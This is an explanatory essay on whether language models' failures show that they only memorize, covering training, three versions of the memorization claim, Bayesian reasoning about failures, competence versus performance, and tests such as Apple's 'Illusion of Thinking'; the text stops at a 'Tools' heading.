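# Memorization or generalization: what the failures of language models do and do not show

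## The claim that language models only memorize

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models' abilities have grown quickly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but throughout that time critics have dismissed them as only repeating, or at best recombining, text that people wrote. They usually point to a simple task that a model got wrong.

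People who claim that language models only memorize can point to how uneven the models' performance is. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best high-school students. A few months later, The Indian Express reported that a software engineer had told several chatbots he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They advised him to walk. Whether this contrast shows that the olympiad solutions were recited depends on how the systems arrived at their answers and on what "memorize" means.

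### How developers train a language model

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers, that turns one list of numbers into another. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion of them, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). The model has no library of documents to consult unless a developer adds a search tool. It stores whatever it retains from its training text in the parameters.

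In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Mitchell's example, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the next token "deserved" should get a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. The error is about 4.6 when *p* is 1 percent and about 0.7 when *p* is 50 percent. Training lowers the average error.

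A language model can reduce its prediction error by storing text or by learning a procedure. Storage works very well for the words of a national anthem, which appear on thousands of web pages. A procedure works better for addition, because one procedure serves every sum. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay that reviews the theory, gives a reason to expect both: training adjusts a network more often and more consistently toward a solution that serves many examples than toward one that serves a single example, so the network tends to learn the shared solution faster.

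A pretrained network continues text and needs more training to become a useful assistant. Workers compare candidate answers, and developers train the model toward the ones the workers prefer. Since late 2024, developers have also greatly expanded another stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the basic procedure in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a late 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps toward a solution, and the solution's grade is then used as the training signal for every step. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, credited this stage with most of the progress of 2025 in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*; the models stayed about the same size while the training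 runs grew much longer.

In this last stage, the model learns from its own attempts, and a line of reasoning that earned a good grade may not appear in any document a person wrote. This makes it harder to describe the model as "repeating the training data". Several of the best-known dismissals of language models were written before this stage existed.

### Degrees of generalization

Memorization means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them or the answers tied to them. Generalization means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. It comes in degrees, depending on how much the new cases differ from the training examples.

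Suppose the training text contained the line 47 + 36 = 83. If a model answers that sum correctly, the answer doesn't show whether the model memorized or generalized. If it correctly answers 52 + 29, which was absent from the text, it has generalized a short distance, to new numbers in the same type of problem. The sum 48,317 + 26,954 is farther away if the training examples were mostly short, because the model has to repeat the procedure over more columns. Addition in base eight, where the digits run from 0 to 7 and a column carries at eight, is farther still. In base eight, 47 + 36 = 105. Seven plus six is thirteen, or one eight and five, so 5 goes down and 1 carries. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is exactly one eight, so 0 goes down and 1 carries again.

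A model that had only stored the familiar sum would answer 83 to the base-eight question, and a model with a flawless procedure for base ten but no knowledge of other bases would too. The wrong answer therefore doesn't distinguish the two, though the second model generalizes to billions of sums it never saw.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, described a real case from the middle of this range. GPT-3 almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five-digit numbers its accuracy fell to 10 percent, and its errors suggested that it did not carry the 1. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to store, but 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. If the 10 percent held across all of them, GPT-3 could add some 800 million pairs correctly, far more than people have ever posted on the web.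 Even at that low accuracy, then, much of what GPT-3 got right was not copied text. Its arithmetic is out of date as a measure of what models can do, since the olympiad systems came five years later.

### Three claims that share a slogan

"It only memorizes" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The *strict memorization claim* is that a model's correct answers are stored training text. A single correct answer that was not in the training data refutes this as a general statement, provided that luck can be ruled out. The *retrieval claim* is that a model finds near matches in its training data and recombines them, without learning rules that hold beyond them. Refuting this requires a correct answer that is far from everything in the data, and people can disagree at length about what counts as far. The *weak-generalization claim* is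 that models do generalize, but much less far or less reliably than people. Because this claim compares models with people, no single success or failure can settle it.

None of the four texts behind the usual slogans makes the strict claim that language models only memorize. Particular answers can still be purely memorized. For example, Mitchell cites a programming benchmark where GPT-4 did very well on problems from before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones.

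The oldest of the slogans comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, by probability and "without any reference to meaning". On this account, the resulting text may well be new, but it lacks meaning. The paper argues that language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on the forms has no access to the meanings. Readers find the output coherent because they are used to supplying a speaker's intentions themselves. If that argument works, it works just as well against a model with perfect scores on every test, so it is a poor guide to what a model will get right. The word "haphazardly" is easier to challenge, because haphazard stitching would be unlikely to produce five olympiad solutions.

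Chiang compares language models to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail and fills the gaps with estimates from what lies on either side. On this view, a model keeps the gist of the web but little of its exact wording. Chiang wrote that GPT-3's arithmetic was not "simple memorization". He also granted that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the principles of arithmetic, so compression and understanding can go together, but he objected that GPT-3 had not done so. He said the analogy would no longer hold if models produced text good enough to train new models on. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly meets this condition, since models now improve using their own output, but only with an outside check to separate good attempts from bad ones.

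*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) states the retrieval claim most clearly. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds that models do "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct a likely completion word by word and so cannot guarantee to reproduce a complete answer from memory. He calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and he puts GPT-3.5 at roughly n = 3,001. A literal table of 3,001-word sequences would contain no match for almost any new prompt of that length, so "approximate" retrieval must involve a lot besides lookup, and he does not say how much.

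He proposed a test. His group took planning problems, including puzzles about stacking blocks, and renamed the objects and actions without changing the logic. Renaming makes no difference to ordinary planning programs, but GPT-4, which had solved about 30 percent of the original block puzzles, did far worse. This is real evidence for retrieval in GPT-4, a model from 2023. His argument about further training is weaker. If a model improves after practice on planning problems, he says that the training has converted planning into retrieval. But if every gain from training counts as retrieval by definition, no such gain could count against his claim, whereas a good score on the renamed puzzles would have.

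Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* in response to an essay in *Nature* which held that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. They accept that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, which contradicts the strict claim, although readers sometimes take their phrase "statistical approximation" to mean memorizing. They deny that good test results amount to general intelligence, because similar behavior can come from very different processes. As an example, they describe pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted photographs they had never seen. Those pigeons generalized by the definition used here. The dispute is over how far such an ability reaches, so the article is closer to the weak-generalization claim than the phrase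 "statistical approximation" suggests.

Sutskever made that third claim most bluntly when he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and one who practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks the models resemble a more extreme version of the first, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations to train them on. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, but he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain the difference, so people must be better at learning.

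Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, reaches a similar view from the engineering side. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that a model trained on the entire public web still has trouble adopting certain writing styles or using simple websites reliably. Developers close such gaps one at a time, with specially prepared data or simulated environments for practice, while a person learns a wider range of tasks from far less data and practice. Ng still expects rapid progress to continue and rejects the idea that the models are good only for demonstrations. Mitchell instead stresses reliability, noting that models answer a question in one wording but have trouble with an equivalent one, and with tasks that differ enough from their training data.

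These are judgments by people with long experience of the systems, and none of the three gives a measurement of the gap. Some of what they say is also about how much practice a model needs to learn a skill, which is different from how widely it can apply the skill afterward, since a model that learns slowly may still learn a general rule.

### The word "jagged"

Much of this argument is now framed in terms of jaggedness. The word comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4. The *jagged frontier* is the uneven boundary between what an AI system can and cannot do. Some tasks fall inside it, while others that seem about equally hard to a person fall outside.

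Karpathy introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post of that title on July 25, 2024. The post gave examples from that summer's models, which could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Newspapers credit him with coining the phrase. A contributor to ADS-L, the American Dialect Society's mailing list, noted that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, had replied to Karpathy by pointing to that earlier paper, which probably inspired the phrase.

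Jaggedness alone does not show whether a model memorizes or generalizes. A lookup table would be jagged, but so would a system that generalizes well from training that covered some fields thoroughly and others hardly at all.

### Questions for judging the claim

A reader who meets a dismissal of this kind, with a failure attached as proof, can take the following questions in order.

1. Which of the three claims is the speaker making?
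2. Which system failed, when, and with what tools and how many attempts? A result from GPT-3 or GPT-4 describes GPT-3 or GPT-4.
3. Did the failure come from the ability in question? Psychologists separate competence, what a system is able to compute under good conditions, from performance, what it does on one occasion. An *auxiliary factor*, such as an awkward answer format or a limit on output length, can spoil the performance and leave the competence intact.
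4. Where the system succeeded, could it have recalled the answer? The worry here is *contamination*, the presence of the test questions or close copies of them in the training data.
5. How far from the training data did the new cases lie, and how did accuracy change with the distance?
6. How do people do on the same task under the same conditions? To call a task "simple" is often *human projection*, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for an AI system.

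## What one failure can prove

People who post a chatbot's mistake usually want to show more than that the chatbot made a mistake. They argue that it failed at some task and therefore cannot generalize. The chatbots that told an engineer to walk to the repair shop did give a wrong answer. That is enough to refute anyone who claims that chatbots always get such questions right. To reach "it cannot generalize", the critic needs three more premises, which usually go unstated:

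1. The system would fail at this task nearly every time, not just on this occasion.
2. It would still fail under better conditions, such as a clearer question or more room to work.
3. A system that lacks this ability does not generalize anywhere else.

We can test the premise about occasions by repeating the question and the premise about conditions by changing them. The last premise is about all the other tasks, so no amount of testing on a single task can support it. The model from the earlier example, which could add only in base ten, would fail at base eight every time, however clearly anyone asked, but it did generalize within base ten.

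A critic with good evidence for the first two premises can draw the narrower conclusion that the system does not generalize to base eight. This finding supports the weak-generalization claim if people manage the same step easily, but it does not support the claim that the system's correct sums were stored text.

### Competence and performance

The premise about conditions depends on the distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) summarizes competence as a speaker's idealized knowledge of the language's grammar. Performance is the use of that knowledge in actual speech, where limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue can interfere.

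An observer who sees only a failure can't tell whether the person lacks the knowledge or has it and failed to use it. The psychologist Chaz Firestone gives everyday examples of both in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Listeners who get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses still know how clauses work, but they run out of working memory. An English speaker who doesn't understand a sentence in Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge to understand it.

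*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. The definition avoids the word "knowledge" because applying it to computer programs is disputed. Performance does not always reflect competence, since a student can pass a test by cheating or be well prepared and fail because of nerves.

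Psychologists who study people accept that someone can succeed at a task without having the ability it is meant to test, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models almost always consider only the first possibility, which they use to discount good results. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid crediting machines with human qualities, but they consider it a bias to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability.

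Infants have some grasp of gravity, even though they drop their favorite toys with no apparent concern that they will fall. Firestone describes experiments that tested this without requiring motor control. Researchers showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or seemed to float in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Dropping toys is a poor test of what infants know about gravity, and an observer who relied on it might wrongly conclude that they don't know unsupported objects fall.

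It is less clear whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. Researchers can trace many human failures to temporary conditions and then control for them, and Millière doubts that a model's failures on a badly designed test are quite the same. He sees a closer parallel inside the network, where several learned mechanisms may compete and the wrong one may win out. He also warns that researchers may apply a double standard, dismissing people's grammatical slips as mere performance errors but demanding nearly perfect scores from a model before granting it any competence.

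### Gwern's maxim

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the writer Gwern (2020) reminded its users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means generating an answer token by token, with each token drawn according to the probabilities the model computes. Gwern reported that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

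The maxim is logically sound for one type of claim, that the system responds correctly to some way of asking. One correct response proves such a claim, and no finite list of failures can refute it. But a single failure does refute the claim that a system always succeeds, which no finite list of successes can prove.

In practice, one correct answer after many prompts is not enough to show that a model has an ability, because the answer may be luck. On a question with four answer options, a system that guesses at random will be right at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. The person rewording the question may also include part of the answer in it, and knows when to stop only because he already knows the answer. A better test is to keep the prompt that worked and try it on new questions.

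The claim that failures cannot prove an ability is absent is true only if "prove" means strict proof, which is rarely available for any claim about the world. Failures can still make it very likely that an ability is missing. Gwern's experience was also with GPT-3, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Rewording the prompt may therefore fix a quite different share of a current model's failures.

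### How much one failure counts

A failure that proves nothing can still be evidence. The numbers in the following example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to have a general rule for some type of problem or to have only stored answers. The reader gives it a new problem, and it fails. A system with the rule would still fail 30 percent of the time because of slips, while a system with only stored answers would fail 95 percent of the time.

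To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of a failure under that hypothesis, then compare the results. For the general rule this is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and for stored answers it is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The general rule's share of the total is 0.15 / 0.625 = 0.24, so one failure has lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.24. A defender of the system would be wrong to dismiss such a large change, but the probability is still far from zero.

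The reader then tries a different new problem, and the system solves it. The chance of success is 0.7 with the rule and 0.05 without it. Weighting these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168 and 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.038, so the probability of a general rule rises from 0.24 to about 0.82. The success outweighs the earlier failure because a system with only stored answers would rarely solve a new problem, whereas a system with the rule would still fail fairly often.

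This advantage disappears if the second problem is easy to guess. If it offers four options, a system with only stored answers succeeds a quarter of the time by guessing. The comparison is then between 0.168 and 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19, and the probability of a general rule rises only to about 0.47.

The result depends on how much more often a system without the rule fails than a system with it. If the first problem had been so tricky that even a system with the rule failed 90 percent of the time, the failure would have lowered the probability that the system has the rule only from 0.50 to about 0.49. The two hypotheses are also too simple, since a system may have a rule that covers only some cases.

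Selection weakens the evidence in much the same way. A commenter in the online forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that people like to share good samples but that "critics like to share bad samples even more". Suppose a critic tries ten problems and publishes one failure without mentioning the other nine results. With the invented figures, a system that has the general rule would fail at least one of the ten problems about 97 percent of the time, so the published failure would leave the probability of a general rule at about 0.49. A reader therefore needs to know how many problems the critic tried.

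### Repeated failures

Five independent failures are much stronger evidence against a general rule than one. A system with the general rule would fail all five problems with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, while a system with only stored answers would do so with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If the two kinds of system were equally likely beforehand, the five failures reduce the probability of a general rule to about 0.3 percent.

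Now suppose that the system with the rule fails only if it can't produce the answer format that all five problems require, and that there is a 30 percent chance it can't. It will then fail all five or none, so the chance of five failures is still 0.3. The probability of a general rule is now about 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.24 after the first failure, because a system with only stored answers had five chances to get one right by luck. The four extra failures add little to the evidence from the first.

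With language models, this can happen because of a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 40 percent and the right answer 35 percent. At temperature zero it will give the wrong answer every time, though it would be right about a third of the time if it sampled answers according to these probabilities. The same commenter wrote that some widely shared GPT-3 errors arose this way. In some cases, he claimed, raising the temperature and ranking several answers would have produced the right one nearly every time.

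If a system succeeds on each try with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability drops to 5 percent. After one failure the bound is 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. After 20 straight failures it is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent, so the system might still succeed on about one try in seven. After 100 straight failures the bound is about 3 percent.

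The 14 percent figure is an upper bound on the success rate, and the true rate may well be zero. The bound applies only to the prompt and settings that the tester used. Whether a rate as high as 14 percent would matter depends on the use. The system would be nearly useless to a customer who asks once, but a programmer who can check answers automatically and allow 50 independent tries would almost always get a correct one.

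### Whether competence can be refuted

A critic may reasonably object that this makes claims of competence unfalsifiable. If a defender can always blame the prompt, the settings or the answer format, no failure could count against a system. That would be the same fault that weakens Kambhampati's retrieval claim, which counted every gain from training as more retrieval.

One way to avoid the problem is to treat every failure as a failure of competence. The linguist Roni Katzir did this in 2023, writing of language models that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy (2023) reconstruct his reasoning in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A model's design, its parameters and the preceding text fully determine its probabilities for the next word, and the model computes them in full every time. A person who has trouble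 with a sentence can recover with more time, but "further time and resources are of no use" to a model.

Later evidence counts against that last claim. Developers now train models to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which letting a model write more of this text improved its results on difficult mathematics and science problems. The same model can fail a problem when limited to a short chain of thought and solve it when allowed a longer one. Katzir's view might still hold for what a model can compute without writing anything down, but most people who dismiss chatbots are making a broader claim.

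A better answer to the objection is to accept an excuse only when it can be tested. Whoever offers it must name, in advance, a change in conditions that will let the system succeed. The change must remove an obstacle without supplying the missing ability. Hu and Levy tested such a change on six models of the GPT-3 period. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Separately, without asking the question, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results, so some models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence but still answered the question about it wrongly. The excuse is fair here because comparing probabilities doesn't teach a model any grammar. Outsiders often can't run this check on commercial models,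 because companies restrict access to the probabilities.

A defense of a model's failure can also be tested. One defense of GPT-3 was that it gave serious answers to nonsense questions only because nobody had told it that it could object. A user called rictic had a prompt that invited it to answer nonsense with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version that also allowed "I don't know" and included three examples to help the model, and he reported every question he ran with it. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" to three meaningful questions. It answered "I don't know" to five questions that Davis considered quite easy and to four harder ones that general knowledge could answer. A system that can recognize nonsense should not mistake meaningful questions for it, so the results with the new prompt did not support the claim that GPT-3 had this ability.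 These results describe a model from 2020, but the same method can be used to test any system.

A failure is much stronger evidence that an ability is missing if it persists after a fair attempt to remove other obstacles. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but they may simply have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers had human parents raise Nim and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability.

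In the invented example, the probability of a general rule was 0.24 after the first failure. Suppose the tester now removes the obstacle blamed for that failure, so that a system with the rule would fail only 5 percent of the time. If the system succeeds, the probability rises to about 0.86. If it fails again, the probability drops to about 0.02, because the second failure is much stronger evidence against the rule than the first.

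People can conclude too much even from a failure of this kind. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Low visual acuity could not explain this, and neither could an unfair choice of answers, since the only options were "same" and "different".

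Kim and colleagues, who ran the tests, blamed the design of feedforward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, without feedback. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The failure was good evidence about those nine networks and how they learned, but weaker evidence about what any feedforward network could do.

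### What one success proves

The same caution applies to successes. If a system solves a problem without luck or outside help, that refutes the claim that it can never solve such a problem, but doesn't show that it has a general ability. It may have recalled the answer, as with the familiar sum 47 + 36, or applied a rule that works for this problem and few others. A correct answer may also have been a guess.

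More successes are stronger evidence of a general rule if the problems are new and differ from one another. In the invented example, one correct answer to a four-option question raised the probability of a general rule from 0.24 to 0.47. Three correct answers in a row, to different questions of that kind, would raise it to about 0.87. But successes can share a cause, just as failures can. If the whole test was in the training data, a hundred correct answers may be little more evidence of a general rule than one.

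One failure is also weak evidence about an ability as broad as generalization. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell quotes a warning against concluding that a model reasons like an expert mathematician because it answered a set of mathematics questions correctly. Expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking, which the questions did not test. A critic who concludes from one wrong answer about a repair shop that chatbots cannot generalize is likewise judging a broad ability by one type of task.

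## Checking a failure for other causes

A tester who suspects that something other than a missing ability caused a failure can nearly always start by changing the same few things: the question, how they ask for and score the answer, the instructions, the tokens, the room the model has to think, the length of the answer, and the tools.

Millière and Rathkopf sort auxiliary factors into three kinds. *Auxiliary task demands* are things a test requires besides the ability it targets, such as following an answer format. *Test-time computational bottlenecks* limit how much computation a model can do before it answers. In *mechanistic interference*, the network has learned a way to solve the problem, but another process in the network disrupts it. Testers can often lower task demands and raise computation limits without examining the network's internals. Interference is harder to rule out, and the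 most direct way to find it is to look inside the network.

### The question itself

A model can fail a puzzle because the puzzle has no solution. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of how language models handle puzzles. In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. In the larger versions the boat held three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across under these rules. The models scored zero on the versions with six or more pairs, but any solver would have done the same.

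People may also disagree on whether a question's intended answer is correct. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drafted 141 everyday choices that each depended on an unstated requirement, such as a couch being too heavy to carry. Five people judged every version of each scenario. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five chose the same action and two auditors agreed that its paired versions differed only in the intended fact. The final test left out 41 of the 141 scenarios. Puzzles posted online to embarrass a chatbot have usually had no such check.

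### How the tester asks for the answer and scores it

A test can place fewer extra demands on a model without making the tested skill itself easier. Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate this with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make a sum harder, while turning the same sum into a story about apples also requires the model to understand the story. If a model solves the bare sum but fails the story version, the failure was not caused by its arithmetic.

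Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on pairs of tests that targeted the same ability. For grammar, they repeated Hu and Levy's comparison of two methods, measuring sentence probabilities and asking explicit questions, with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked each question with the sentences in both orders, so a model that always favored the first sentence would score 50 percent. The models again generally scored higher when tested by probabilities. On the explicit questions, the models from two of the five families did little better than chance.

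The new finding was that the gap mostly shrank as the models grew. It also shrank when models had to predict the last word of a passage, and when they had to complete patterns of digits either by writing the answer or by choosing from a list. The exception was a set of trick questions, for which the link between model size and the gap was not statistically reliable. One question described a chair and a coat that cost $13 together, with the chair costing $10 more than the coat, and asked for the price of the coat. (It is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.) Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

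A failure on an explicit question is therefore weaker evidence against a small model than against a large one. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to current chatbots, because all 13 models were pretrained without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Scoring can also produce failures. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked a model whether to walk or drive to a car wash and scored the replies by searching for the words "walk" and "drive". Replies that discussed both options counted as ambiguous, so every version of the experiment scored 0 percent until Jo rewrote the scorer. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and gave it the hidden requirement behind each scenario. In some questions they had removed that requirement, which changed the right answer, and the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong.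 When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors on 480 responses.

### Instructions and examples

Comparing language models with people is unfair if only the people get to practice. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could choose the right verb form in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Here "holds" has to agree with "man", despite the nearer "cabinets", and "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the clause between them. People did better than the models on the difficult cases.

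As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no explanation of the task. Andrew Lampinen reran the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, which was still less preparation than the people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance at first on the hardest sentences. Someone who had tested them without practice might have concluded that people can't process nested clauses.

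The examples probably showed the models what the task was, rather than teaching them the grammar. A handful of examples is very little to learn a grammar from, and copying them would not explain the models' success with deeper nesting.

### Tokenization

In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. Critics widely cited this as proof that the models understand nothing, but the models receive tokens instead of letters. "Strawberry" might arrive as three numbers that stand for "str", "aw" and "berry", and those numbers don't show which letters the tokens contain. To count the r's, a model has to have learned how each token is spelled.

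A tester can check whether tokenization caused the miscount by writing the word as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, which splits the letters into separate tokens. This gives the model the spelling but not the count. If the model now answers correctly, the spelling was what it lacked. If it still answers incorrectly, tokenization is a poor explanation for the failure.

Tokenization does not fully explain the strawberry failure. In *Why Do Large Language Models Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested several models on a large number of words and found that the models could recognize which letters a word contained but had trouble counting them. Errors were most strongly associated with letters that occurred more than once. So the strawberry failure was partly a real weakness in counting, but that is far from showing that a model's correct answers are stored text. "Strawberry" is now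 useless as a test because the correct answer is all over the web, so a tester should use less famous words.

### Room to think

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. Each token of a chain of thought gives it another round of computation, in which it can use the results it has already written down. A person who fails to multiply two long numbers in his head may succeed with pen and paper for the same reason.

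The written steps may supply hints as well as time for computation. An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) separates the two, because it can repeat its internal computation before producing a word. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The text and the parameters stayed the same, so only the amount of computation had changed.

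A tester should therefore record whether thinking was on and how many tokens the model could use for it. A failure that disappears with a larger token budget is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, though it still matters a great deal for a product that has to answer quickly.

### Output length and *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple's study became the best-known case against reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. They also wanted the answers to be less likely to appear in the training data than those of standard mathematics tests. Besides the river crossing, they used a puzzle about swapping two groups of checkers, one about rearranging stacks of blocks, and the Tower of Hanoi. A simulator checked each move.

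"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on, against similar models that answered directly, using puzzles of increasing size. The direct models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both types fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

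The Tower of Hanoi starts with *n* discs on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the tower on another peg. The largest disc can move only when the other *n* − 1 discs are all on the spare peg. If T(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, getting them there takes T(*n* − 1), moving the largest disc takes one, and putting the others back on top takes T(*n* − 1) again:

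T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which is 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 discs need 32,767.

Apple required the models to write out every move. Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that this treats not printing the solution as not knowing it. Some models had stopped partway and written that the pattern continued, and the simulator counted that as a failure. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and it contained mistakes, so the arithmetic is worth redoing.

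Assuming ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 discs needs about 328,000 tokens and the solution for 13 needs about 82,000. Apple's limit was about 64,000, so no model could have printed either one. But the solution for ten discs needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the accuracy of the models Apple tested had already dropped to around zero at that size. The limit therefore explains the failures on the tallest towers but not the collapse that began on shorter ones.

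A small error rate could explain more of the failure. A hypothetical model that makes each move correctly 99.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, would solve the puzzle with five discs (31 moves) about 86 percent of the time. With eight discs (255 moves) it would succeed 28 percent of the time, and with ten (1,023 moves) less than 1 percent. Its score collapses even though its accuracy on each move stays the same, because a single mistake counts as total failure. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either.

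Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long, and the models still struggled at about eight discs. When the researchers used only solvable versions of the river crossing, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The impossible versions had therefore made the models look much worse at the river crossing than they were, but their difficulty with the tower was at least partly real.

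The replies don't undermine one of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved the five-disc tower almost every time but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which has a solution of only 11 moves. It typically made an illegal move after about four, whereas on the ten-disc tower it could make around 100 correct moves. Neither the length of the solution nor impossibility can explain this failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river crossings, which would fit the weak-generalization claim and perhaps the retrieval claim. The later success with 100 pairs doesn't overturn the result, because that version needs a bigger boat, which lets a simple routine ferry everyone across. But failing this one puzzle cannot show that the model's thinking was an illusion in general, especially as thinking clearly helped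 on the medium puzzles.

### Tools

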